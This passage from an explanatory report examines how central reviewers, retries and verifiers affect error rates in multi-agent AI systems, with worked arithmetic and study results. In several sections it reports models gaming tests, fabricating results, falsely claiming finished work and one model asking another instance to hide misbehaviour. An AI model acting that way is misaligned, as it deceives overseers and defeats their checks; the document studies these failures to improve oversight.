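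The effects of about 45% of the failures appear only late. An agent that repeats the same search forty times may use up its budget and hand in nothing, or it may eventually hand in a sound result, which the auditor will approve without seeing the repeated searches. In one trace from the study, a supervising agent tried several times to log in to a phone application with the wrong kind of username. The agent responsible for the phone had the information that the application required a phone number but never passed it on. A reviewer at the end would have seen only that the task had failed.

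The remedy for this kind of failure is to check earlier. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on the role of human judgment in autonomous systems, connects the three groups of the taxonomy with three places for a check: the specifications that each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the completion criteria for the joint result. A reviewer who sees only the combined heat-pump report covers only the completion criteria. A gate that reviews each country's part as it comes in also covers the handoffs, so if a worker writes about air conditioners instead, only that part is wasted and not the whole report. Neither arrangement detects a worker that is stuck in a loop and never submits, which takes a time limit or a monitor that follows the run.

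The remaining 7% are cases in which an agent guessed at an unclear brief. Suppose the user wants to know how many heat pumps each country bought, but the orchestrator asks for "market size" in its brief. The worker assigned to Poland reports a figure in euros from a good source. If the auditor's criteria come from the same brief, the auditor has no grounds for rejecting that work. Adding reviewers helps only if one of them goes back to the user's original request.

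Seven per cent is probably too low for this kind of fault, because the taxonomy labels what the agents did and has no entry for a task that the user or the orchestrator misstated from the start. If every agent faithfully carries out a wrong instruction, the run looks like a success in the trace.

### From failures to prevention

"Just under half" is at best an upper limit on the share of failures that central review could prevent. Review would reach that limit only if the reviewer never missed a fault and the workers always managed to resolve the reviewer's objections. Traces record what went wrong in runs as they happened. Finding out how often a reviewer would have changed the outcome requires rerunning the same tasks with the reviewer in place and counting how many faults reviewers catch.

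Two features of the traces weaken the inference further. Some of the frameworks, including ChatDev, still failed often even though they already had agents for reviewing or testing. Cemri and colleagues also found verification failures in runs that had succeeded. In those runs, the output was right even though nobody had checked it properly, so a reviewer would have added work without improving the result.

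Two small trials tested a stronger check. The first changed ChatDev so that a run could end only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with all review comments, or when the run reached a maximum number of rounds. On 32 programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25% to 40.6%, or five more working programs. Clearer prompts alone raised it to 34.4%. In the second trial, agents solved mathematics problems and only a verifier could end their discussion. With GPT-4, accuracy rose only from 84.75% to 85.5%. With GPT-4o, it rose from about 84% to 89%, but better prompts achieved the same.

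The ChatDev result is encouraging for required approval, though it covers only five programs. Some of the gain may also come from the extra rounds the new process gave the agents. In the mathematics trial, the verifier added nothing that a better prompt couldn't provide.

### Claims of success from newer models

In one trace from the study, an editor agent claimed an edit that it never made. Better models might make such claims less often. The obvious place to check is system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

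Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) acknowledges "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It also reports that Opus 5 makes up factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, though it is more accurate overall. An auditor therefore shouldn't take a worker's confident tone as evidence for the Polish number.

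System cards also give rates of cheating, which is related to but distinct from falsely claiming success. Developers give a model a coding problem that has no honest solution and see whether it makes the tests pass by a trick instead of reporting that the task can't be done. *Section 4a*, part of a third-party digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model's rate of such tricks at 37.5%, or 20% when the prompt told it not to cheat. For the earlier Opus 4.6, the rates were 45% and 37.5%. Both models cheated less when told not to but still did it, which is another argument for controlling acceptance through permissions rather than prompts.

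All these rates depend heavily on what the evaluators count. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes an impossible coding task on which GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a deception rate of 57%, which fell to 2.1% when Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception. So it makes little sense to compare percentages from different developers' system cards, or to use them to predict how many false reports a particular team of workers will submit. A builder who needs that number has to compare a sample of the team's own reports with their traces, as Yang and colleagues did.

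How evaluators treat cheating can also greatly change a model's measured ability. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

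METR usually counts a cheated task as a failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheated tasks gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

These were test tasks, and METR did not measure how often the model claimed to have finished honest work. But a review step that accepts any work that passes automated tests would have scored GPT-5.6 Sol in the way that produced the figure of over 270 hours. So the auditor has to look at how the worker got its result, and the worker shouldn't be able to read or change the tests.

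The auditor may also need protection from the workers. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, the model tried to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 as mentioning "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Cheating and fabrication may go together. *Why do models task game* found that models which cheat more on long tasks also tend to make up more plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that doesn't exist. The paper calls this weak evidence of a common tendency.

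### Honest reports of poor work

In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the lead agents were mostly honest, but their work was still not good enough. Each agent received the central question of a not-yet-public paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with $3,000 to spend on model use and computing power for experiments. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

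The researchers who judged the papers knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to the same questions, so they weren't neutral. But the agents' own reviewers agreed with them. In fifteen rounds of self-review, a subagent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance. The lead agents didn't hide this, and one final report gave the verdict as "Weak Reject". If central review had been required, neither paper would have been accepted, and the user would have received nothing after six days.

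The AI reviewers named many of the weaknesses that the human experts later considered most serious, such as hand-picked test examples, but listed them among numerous minor points. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One also ran a series of stronger experiments that its reviewer had demanded, but neither agent abandoned its approach and started again. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so their results can't show whether the AI reviewers recognised bad work or would have rejected anything.

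The subagents were less reliably honest. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent made up or misrepresented a result. The lead agent, which had specific instructions to double-check its subagents' work, uncovered all five, and none of the false results reached the final papers. That is a good record, but five cases are too few to establish a catch rate. The check was also only an instruction, and the same agents lost track of several other instructions over the six days. They cut short the exploration phase and exceeded the page limit, and one never used the paid review that the researchers had given it.

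## What simple models predict about errors, retries and agreement

The share of finished work that is wrong depends on the reviewer's catch rate, how often the workers make mistakes, how often the reviewer rejects sound work, and what happens after a rejection. In the earlier example of 500 parts, rejected parts were discarded. In most working systems, the worker tries again until the reviewer approves, and simple arithmetic gives the share of faults that remain.

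### Redoing work until it passes

Suppose a worker gets 10% of its parts wrong, and the auditor catches 80% of faulty parts but also rejects 10% of sound ones. Of 1,000 parts, 100 are faulty, and 20 of those pass. The other 900 are sound, and 810 of those pass. The auditor therefore accepts 830 parts, of which 20 (2.4%) are faulty.

The worker then redoes the 170 rejected parts. If the new attempts are no better or worse than the first ones, every round adds faulty and sound parts to the accepted pile in the same ratio of 20 to 810. The error rate therefore stays at 2.4% however many rounds it takes. With p for the worker's error rate, d for the catch rate, f for the false rejection rate and e for the error rate among accepted work, the formula is:

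e = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The top of the fraction is the chance that an attempt is faulty and passes, and the bottom is the chance that an attempt passes, faulty or not. That chance is 83% here, so an accepted part takes about 1.2 attempts on average. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive an equivalent formula in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, as part of a theory of the computing resources that agents use. The formula assumes that each attempt is independent of the ones before it.

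False rejections mostly slow the work down, but they also let some extra faults through. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, writes that in a retry loop they reduce "throughput, not precision". This is approximately true only when false rejections are rare. If the auditor in the example rejected half of the sound parts, e would be 4.3%, against 2.2% with no false rejections, because every sound part sent back gives the worker another chance to get it wrong.

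Small error rates add up when a job has many parts. If each of eight parts has a 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one error without review is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57.0%. Review by a single auditor, with retries, lowers this to 17.7%, so roughly one job in six still contains an error even though the error rate per part looks low. Adding a second auditor with the same rates and independent errors would reduce the chance to about 4.3%.

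Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of compounding on GPT-6 Astra, with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, each using the previous result. They measured an error rate of 4.9% per step and predicted from it that 44.8% of unchecked chains would end correctly, and 51 of 100 did. However, a single error rate for all steps didn't describe the data. When they sampled the same step repeatedly, the share of wrong answers varied sharply from one step to another, which matters a great deal for a retry loop.

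### Hard tasks and repeated attempts

Now suppose the same auditor reviews a task that the worker gets wrong 90% of the time. Of 1,000 attempts, 900 are faulty and 180 of those pass, while 100 are sound and 90 of those pass, so two thirds of the accepted work is wrong. The auditor still catches 80% of the faulty attempts, but there are now so many that the ones it misses outnumber the sound attempts.

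In *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theory of building reliable problem-solvers from unreliable ones, an approval multiplies the odds that the work is right by a fixed number, (1 − f)/(1 − d), which is 4.5 for this auditor. Approval raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 40 to 1 on the easy task, but only from 1 to 9 to 1 to 2 on the hard task. Once the worker's error rate exceeds about 82%, most of what this auditor accepts is wrong. To reduce the error rate in accepted work on the hard task to 2.4% without more false rejections, the auditor would have to catch 99.75% of the faults. If it rejected sound and faulty work equally often, the multiplier would be 1 and its approval would not change the odds.

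A real job usually mixes easy and hard parts, and nobody labels them in advance. The table assumes a worker error rate of 10% on half of the parts and 90% on the other half, with the same auditor for all of them.

| Attempts allowed per part | Parts that end with an accepted output | Faulty share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 26.9% |
| no limit | 100% | 34.5% |

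With the average worker error of 50%, the formula gives an error rate of 18.2% among accepted outputs, which is correct only when each part gets a single attempt. With retries, most of the easy parts pass on the first attempt, so the later rounds consist almost entirely of hard ones. Removing a three-attempt limit adds nearly two wrong accepted outputs for every right one. An output that passes on its fourth attempt is wrong 64% of the time.

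Two studies also found this effect. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled repeated attempts at programming tasks, with a penalty for code that passed its tests but contained subtle bugs. The benefit of further attempts soon shrank and then became negative, because the first few attempts had solved the easy tasks and the remaining tasks were more likely to produce false passes. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had passed. The share of wrong answers rose with the number of attempts the model had needed. AI judges doing the same recheck underestimated the problem.

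The number of attempts is therefore useful evidence and is easy to record, but the manager in the Team of Rivals never receives it.

A cap on retries changes how often the system accepts an output, but not how reliable an approval is on any one task. On the hard task, 66.7% of accepted outputs are wrong whether the worker gets one attempt or fifty. If each attempt passes with probability s, Aksu's formula puts the chance of an acceptance within T attempts at 1 − (1 − s)^T. With a cap of three, that is 99.5% on the easy task and 61.1% on the hard one. A cap therefore mostly stops hard tasks, which improves accepted work overall by raising the share that comes from easy ones.

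The benefit disappears if the system delivers the last attempt anyway when retries run out. On the hard task, 98.6% of rejected attempts are faulty. The system should instead report the part as unfinished, or pass it to a stronger worker or a person. A stronger worker raises the chance that an attempt is correct before the auditor reviews it, which more attempts by the same worker don't do.

Retries can do better or worse than the formula predicts, because they are rarely independent. A worker that learns from the auditor which figure has no source may well fix it, which lowers its error rate. But a worker can also resubmit the same faulty text. If the auditor had an independent 20% chance of passing that text each time, it would get through within three tries 48.8% of the time. Real verdicts on identical text probably vary less, but a gate can remove the risk by refusing any text whose fingerprint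 matches that of a text the auditor has already rejected.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

How much a second auditor helps depends on how often both miss the same faults. If each catches 80% of faults and they miss faults independently, 4% (20% of 20%) get past both, so the pair catches 96%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the pair still catches only 80%. Between these extremes, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses, so a correlation of 0.5 gives a combined catch rate of 88%. Requiring both approvals also increases the share of sound work rejected, from 10% to as much as 19%.

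In theory, adding more reviewers in a row reduces errors even further. Aksu considers a case where 55% of answers are initially right and each reviewer passes 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Five independent reviews leave an error rate of 0.08%. Aksu left open what happens when the reviewers' errors are partly correlated, and Han set out to answer that question.

In Han's model, each wrong answer has its own probability that a reviewer will approve it, so some are easy to spot and others get past nearly every reviewer. The table shows one of his examples, in which half of the answers start out wrong. Reviewers approve 30% of the wrong answers on average and never reject a right one, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

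| Reviews that an answer must pass | Error among accepted answers if reviews were independent | Error with correlated reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first review lowers the error rate by the same amount in both columns. After that, the remaining wrong answers have already fooled at least one reviewer, so each further review catches a smaller share of them. If 10% of the wrong answers fool every reviewer of that kind, the error rate in this example cannot fall below about 9%, however many reviews the builder adds.

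Adding reviews can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. In Han's second example, reviewers also reject right answers, at rates that vary from answer to answer. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69.0% after one review to 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after twenty. By then, the remaining wrong answers are ones that nearly always pass, while each review keeps removing some right ones. These figures are calculated for invented populations rather than measured from real reviewers, so the turning point at five has no wider significance.

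In a related result, Aksu shows that reviewers who all work from the same evidence can't do better than the best judgment that evidence allows, however a system combines their verdicts. If five auditors read only the Polish worker's summary, none of them can learn that the number is missing from the trade association's page, so one auditor who opens the page could be more useful than all five.

The most important correlation is between the worker's errors and the reviewer's misses. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) gives the chance that a worker errs and the reviewer misses it as pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), where p is the worker's error rate, q is the reviewer's overall chance of a miss, and ρ is the correlation between the two. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, independence gives 2%, as in the first example, but a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 5.6%. The reviewer then catches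 only 44% of this worker's errors, and the error rate among accepted work is about 6.5% instead of 2.4%.

The formula for e still holds, but the catch rate d has to be measured on faults that this worker really makes. A reviewer tested on somebody else's errors, or on errors planted by hand, may catch 80% of them and perform much worse in use. Han makes the same point and proposes a test of the correlation between reviews that takes fairly little work, in which the reviewer judges each of a sample of the worker's own wrong outputs twice. How often the two verdicts agree is enough to estimate the correlation, but finding out whether the reviewer misses some faults every time takes many more verdicts.

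### An error bound for centrally checked teams

Banu's Theorem 4 applies similar reasoning to a whole team. It limits the team's error amplification, which is the chance that the team's combined result is wrong divided by the chance that one worker gets its own part wrong. For n workers whose outputs nobody checks, this ratio is at most n. If a central agent sees every output and catches a share d of the errors, it is at most n(1 − d).

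The proof starts with the probability that an error survives in a given part, which is p(1 − d). The probability that an error survives in at least one of n parts is at most n times that, and dividing by p gives the bound. The theorem assumes that workers err independently, that a single surviving error spoils the result, and that the catch rate is about the same for every part. In Banu's example, three programming agents each err 10% of the time. The combined change fails 27.1% of the time without review and about 14.3% of the time with a reviewer that catches half of the errors.

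The bound on the failure rate is slightly too low for a gate with retries. For eight parts, p = 0.1 and d = 0.8, it caps the failure rate at 16%, but the retry formula gives 17.7%. This is because the theorem treats a caught error as gone, while in a retry loop the worker has to replace the rejected part, and the replacement may be wrong too. The gap is much wider on hard tasks. With p = 0.9, the theorem's exact expression gives a failure rate of 79.6% for the same eight parts, while the retry formula gives 99.98%.

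The theorem also takes the catch rate, d, as given. A central agent can see every output, but d could still be close to zero. Banu warns against estimating d from the benchmark of Kim and colleagues, who reported error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. The ratio of these figures would imply a catch rate of about 74%, but they average over very different tasks and architectures, so they support the theorem's ordering of the two designs without measuring n or d.

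### Nine votes and one verifier

A builder who can't check every output has to choose which ones to check, and disagreement among workers seems like a natural guide. Krishnamaneni examines this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. It covers all 512 possible combinations of nine yes-or-no votes and uses no language model.

In one simple model, nine workers each answer whether heat-pump sales in Poland rose last year. Normally each worker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. In 10% of cases the workers share a failure, such as all reading the same outdated page, and each is then wrong 80% of the time. The system can accept the majority's answer or call a verifier, whose answer replaces it. The verifier is wrong 2% of the time, whether or not the workers share a failure.

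Trusting agreement and checking only close votes would work well without shared failures. The majority would be wrong in only 1.96% of cases, and checking just the 5–4 votes would lower that to 0.47%. With shared failures, the majority is wrong in 11.57% of cases, and about 85% of those errors happen during a shared failure. More voters would hardly help. Aksu proves that as voters are added, the error rate approaches the share of cases in which a common cause makes the typical voter worse than chance, which is 10% here.

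Checking close votes (5–4 and 6–3) means calling the verifier in 26.15% of cases, and it reduces the error to 7.93%. The same number of checks on random cases reduces it to 9.06%. But if workers err 90% of the time during a shared failure, random checks do better, leaving an error of 9.41%, compared with 9.98% for close-vote checks and 11.75% for no checks.

The next table shows why. It applies Krishnamaneni's formulas to each possible split of the vote.

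| Vote | Majority wrong, if workers err 80% of the time in a shared failure | Majority wrong, if they err 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

When a shared failure makes each of nine workers 80% likely to be wrong, they agree with one another exactly as often as they do under normal conditions, when each is 80% likely to be right. The size of the majority therefore can't be used to detect the failure, and only close votes appear riskier than the rest.

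At 90%, the workers agree more often during a failure than in normal cases. They are unanimous in about 13% of normal cases, almost always correctly, and in about 39% of failures, almost always wrongly. Since failures are a tenth of all cases, unanimous right answers make up 12.1% of the total and unanimous wrong ones 3.9%. Nearly a quarter of unanimous votes are therefore wrong, a larger share than for any other split. Workers with a 20% error rate should agree less often than this if they answer independently, so unanimity becomes a sign that something they share produced the answer.

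A check helps most where the majority's expected error exceeds the verifier's by the most. Unanimous votes should therefore be checked first, then 5–4 votes, with the small remainder of the budget going to 8–1 votes. This lowers the error to 6.73% with the same number of checks. The close-vote rule would check the 6–3 votes, which are the safest.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* studies a similar choice between a check that uses few resources and one that uses more. It finds that an optimal policy has two thresholds. The policy accepts work that scores above the upper threshold, rejects work that scores below the lower one and sends the rest to the more demanding check. This fits the nine-vote model only if the score reflects the chance that the work is right. At 90%, the size of the majority doesn't reflect that chance, because a 9–0 vote is less reliable than a 6–3 vote. A builder would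 first have to convert each split into its measured error rate.

Checking everything with a verifier that doesn't share the workers' failure would leave an error of 2%, lower than under any of these policies. But with nine workers at 80% and a verifier that is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none.

The model's figures depend on its assumptions. Real outputs are seldom yes-or-no votes, checks differ in price, and Krishnamaneni chose the frequency and severity of shared failures instead of measuring them. A builder has to test a live system to know whether unanimity is reassuring or suspicious. Krishnamaneni suggests sampling cases with known answers at every majority size, estimating how often the majority and the verifier err at each size, and then testing the resulting ranking on separate cases.

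*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* (2026) describes AgentAuditor, which goes beyond counting votes by comparing the workers' reasoning where it diverges and judging the evidence for each branch. The paper trains the judge on cases where the majority was wrong and reports accuracy gains of up to 5 percentage points. But if all the workers copied the same wrong figure from the same page, their reasoning may not diverge anywhere that matters.

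According to Krishnamaneni, the CAVEAT preprint by Guo, Jin, Shan and Han (2026) describes a method for allocating verifier calls based on both the dependencies among claims and the correlation between judgments. In the heat-pump report, such a method might check the Polish figure before a more doubtful detail, because the ranking of the five markets and the summary both depend on that figure.

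## Controlled comparisons of agent teams with and without central checking

The calculations above assume error rates and catch rates. Experiments can instead give the same tasks to teams with and without central checking and count how many each team solves. Kim and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The revised version of their paper covers 260 configurations, each combining one design, one model and one benchmark. The models are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from 2025, so newer ones have since overtaken them.

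In the independent design, three agents work without seeing one another's work, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator divides the task among three workers, reads their findings, cross-checks the reasoning and combines the results. This can run for up to five rounds, with up to three steps per worker in each round. It is looser than a review gate because the orchestrator doesn't have to record a verdict on each output.

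The table gives the average share of tasks that each design solved. Where the paper reports only a percentage change from the single agent, the share is calculated from that change.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | questions for a financial analyst | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| WorkBench | office work with 16 tools | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
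| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information across many websites | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in the game Minecraft | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported software bugs | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The centralized team did better than the independent team on five of the six benchmarks, by 6 to 11 percentage points. The exception is Terminal-Bench, where each configuration ran on only 20 tasks and a typical result is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Compared with a single agent, the centralized team was clearly ahead only on financial analysis, where it solved 80.8% more tasks. On PlanCraft, it solved 50.3% fewer tasks than the single agent.

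The paper gives average success rates of 0.463 for the centralized team, 0.370 for the independent team and 0.466 for the single agent. These match the averages of the first four rows of the table, while averaging all six rows gives about 0.44, 0.38 and 0.46. Either way, the team with a central orchestrator did better than the team without one, but not better than the single agent.

Financial questions are easy to split into parts. In the paper's example, one worker covers news and regulation, another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, while a single agent goes through its sources one by one and examines none of them in depth. The independent team also improved a lot on these questions without any checking, from 0.35 to 0.55. This was about 70% of the centralized team's gain, so most of that gain probably came from having several agents research in parallel.

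PlanCraft tasks don't divide well among agents. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. The centralized team sent one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although the lookup is instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about a job that needed only a few steps, which checking could not make up for.

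### Why 17.2 is not a ratio of wrong answers

The study's most quoted result is its pair of error amplification figures, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. The single agent failed on 53.4% of its tasks, so the first figure cannot mean that unchecked teams give 17.2 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, which would be a failure rate above 900%. Both figures also exceed three, the maximum under Banu's theorem for a team of three workers.

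The revised paper separates two measures. Task-level amplification is a team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which Kim and colleagues put at about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the paper's average success rates, it is 1.18 for the independent team, which failed on 63.0% of tasks, and 1.01 for the centralized team. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure trace-level amplification, which Kim and colleagues describe as the extra computational work that arises when coordination between agents fails. They estimate it from the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the traces.

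This definition is hard to reconcile with the paper's classification of errors, which gives independent teams a coordination failure rate of 0% because their agents never coordinate. It is therefore unclear what the 17.2 measures for these teams.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether trace-level amplification helps predict success. In their regression it had no significant effect (p = 0.658, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and neither did its interaction with the number of tools. Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was initially significant (p = 0.022), but it wasn't among the three effects that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that efficiency and overhead explain the differences between designs better than the spread of errors does.

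However, the regression is weak evidence on this point. The paper assigns each design a single amplification value for all benchmarks, so the regression uses only five values, and the other measures of coordination change along with them. The result means that a builder has no good reason to use 17.2 or 4.4 to estimate how many errors a review step would prevent, not that errors are harmless.

### How much of the difference comes from checking

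The orchestrator plans the work and combines the results as well as checking them, so the gap between centralized and independent teams reflects all three roles. Error rates by type give some idea of what each role contributes. Logical contradictions dropped from 16.8% in independent teams to 9.1% in centralized ones, and numerical errors that build up over several steps dropped from 23.2% to 18.3%. The largest drop, from 24.1% to 8.3%, was in failures to mention something the agents had already established. Kim and colleagues attribute that drop to the orchestrator's synthesis, so it came from combining outputs well rather than from rejecting bad ones.

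Peer debate reduced the same errors to 11.5%, 18.3% and 11.2% without a central agent. The decentralized team's average success rate of 0.477 was also slightly higher than the centralized team's. So having agents check one another's work seems to help, but the study gives little reason to prefer central checking to peer checking. It didn't test a rule that blocks unapproved work under either arrangement.

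The amount of work also differed. Kim and colleagues write that they gave all designs the same token budget, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. But centralized teams took 27.7 turns per task and single agents took 7.2, which is where the paper's 285% overhead comes from. Centralized teams also solved only about a third as many tasks per thousand tokens. Since both designs solved nearly the same share of tasks, the centralized teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The settings in the paper's appendix also allowed centralized teams more steps. A single agent could take 10, while three centralized workers could take up to 45 between them.

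The matched budget may have covered only some of the tokens, in which case the single agent did as well as the centralized team with far fewer resources. The independent team took only 11.4 turns, so some of the centralized team's lead over it may come from working longer.

In a smaller trial on BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models within centralized teams. A strong orchestrator with weak workers did worse than a weak orchestrator with strong workers in all three model families: 0.19 against 0.21 for OpenAI's models, 0.37 against 0.42 for Anthropic's and 0.18 against 0.23 for Google's. The differences are small, but they are consistent with the expectation that even a good reviewer achieves little by ordering retries if the workers seldom produce sound work.

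The advantage of centralized teams over independent teams did carry over to three newer models on the same benchmark, and centralized teams also beat single agents with all three. With GPT-5.2, centralized teams solved 48% of the tasks, independent teams 35% and single agents 45%. The corresponding figures were 44%, 40% and 36% with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 48%, 36% and 34% with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

The study's statistically strongest finding is that teams gain less as the single agent gets better. The gains end when one agent can solve roughly 45% of the tasks by itself. If this still holds, central coordination will raise success rates less with current models than it did with 2025 models. A review step could still be worthwhile for the errors that remain, but an average success rate doesn't measure whether it catches them.

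### Teams with a deliberately faulty agent

One way to measure what a reviewer adds is to plant errors and see how many still do damage. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, did this with six existing multi-agent systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Those models are now outdated, but the experiments tested adding a reviewer to an otherwise unchanged system, which Kim and colleagues didn't do.

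The researchers made one agent in each system faulty without telling the others. One method rewrote the agent's instructions so that it still did its job but added subtle errors. The other intercepted the agent's messages and, by default, replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in each with wrong ones. The systems then worked on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation.

Hierarchical systems, in which one agent stands above others that work together, lost 5.5% of their performance on average. Flat systems, whose agents all talk to each other, lost 10.5%, and linear ones, which pass work down a chain, lost 23.7%. (The paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two methods, so the exact size of their loss is uncertain.)

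Huang and colleagues attribute this result to the hierarchical systems having several agents attempt the same subtask, so that the agent above them sees more than one version of the answer. In one of these systems, a judge decides between two debaters. This is closer to giving three workers the same assignment than to checking one worker's text against its sources, so the result is not clear evidence for central review. The linear systems lost the most, even though both ended with an agent that tested the code. The mix of tasks may also have contributed, because programming suffered more than any other task, and the two systems that did nothing else were a linear one and a flat one.

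Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. An Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. A Challenger is an added instruction for the existing agents to question what they receive. The table shows the percentage of programming problems that one of the linear systems solved.

| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
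| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The Inspector alone recovered about 95% of the loss from faulty instructions and 76% of the loss from altered messages. The Challenger, a form of peer review, did almost as well as the Inspector against one kind of fault and better against the other. The paper's headline figure of 96.4%, in the second row, is for both remedies together.

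In the first row, which has no planted errors, the system still got almost a quarter of the problems wrong, and adding the Inspector raised its score by just 0.2 points. The Inspector undid most of the damage from planted errors but made almost no difference to the system's own mistakes. Correlated errors could explain this. The result supports the earlier advice to measure a reviewer's catch rate on the workers' real mistakes, not on planted ones.

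The agents spotted an error in one program when the code had no comments, but all six systems accepted the same code after someone added a short comment that the bug had been fixed. A worker's account of its own work can mislead an auditor in the same way.

Faults in the agents that give instructions did more harm than faults in the agents that follow them. In the MetaGPT system, the programming score was 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. A gate that reviews only the workers' outputs would leave the instructing agents unchecked.

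Planting errors sometimes improved the results. In one case, Huang and colleagues added an obvious mistake next to an existing bug. Another agent's correction request mentioned only the planted mistake, but the coder fixed both. Some of the benefit of a review may therefore come from making the worker look at its work again, whatever the reviewer found.

Later work has tested other kinds of faulty agent. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes a system in which agents publish findings to a shared store and no agent has an assigned job. Adding an agent that failed at every step to a group of seven healthy agents left the group's score unchanged at 19.4%, but the faulty agent returned only error messages and so published nothing. A worker that publishes an invented Polish sales figure is a harder problem because other agents may build on it. *From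 Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual agents respond to errors and combines these measurements to predict how strongly errors will spread through a system.

### One check at the end or one after every step

Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee's 2025 conference paper, *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, compared three places to put the checks in the same system. The system's agents answered 50 questions about Wikipedia articles. The first agent classified each question, the second retrieved information and drafted an answer, and the third condensed the answer.

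In the centralized version, the system checked the final answer once. In the distributed version, each agent checked its own output, and if the output failed, the agent tried again or stopped. A hybrid version used confidence thresholds and rules to decide when to check. A language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Version | Helpfulness | Task completion | Relevance | Transparency | Seconds per question |
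|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 22.0 |
| Distributed | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 102.4 |
| Hybrid | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 20.9 |

The quality scores are close, and with only 50 questions the small differences could easily be due to chance. The distributed version explained its reasoning more clearly but took almost five times as long because it ran more checks and retries. This doesn't show that central review is inherently faster, since a gate that sent every agent's output to a central auditor would also run a check after each step.

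A builder can't learn from the paper how many wrong answers each version let through. Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee used the same evaluation software for the checks inside the system and for the final scores, so an error the software tends to miss could pass the check and then receive a good score. They also did not test a version without checks, which would have shown whether any of the three improved the answers.

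### Removing only the reviewer

Researchers can isolate a reviewer's contribution by removing it from the system and rerunning the same tasks, which is called an ablation. Papers from 2026 that do this report anything from a large loss to a tiny improvement.

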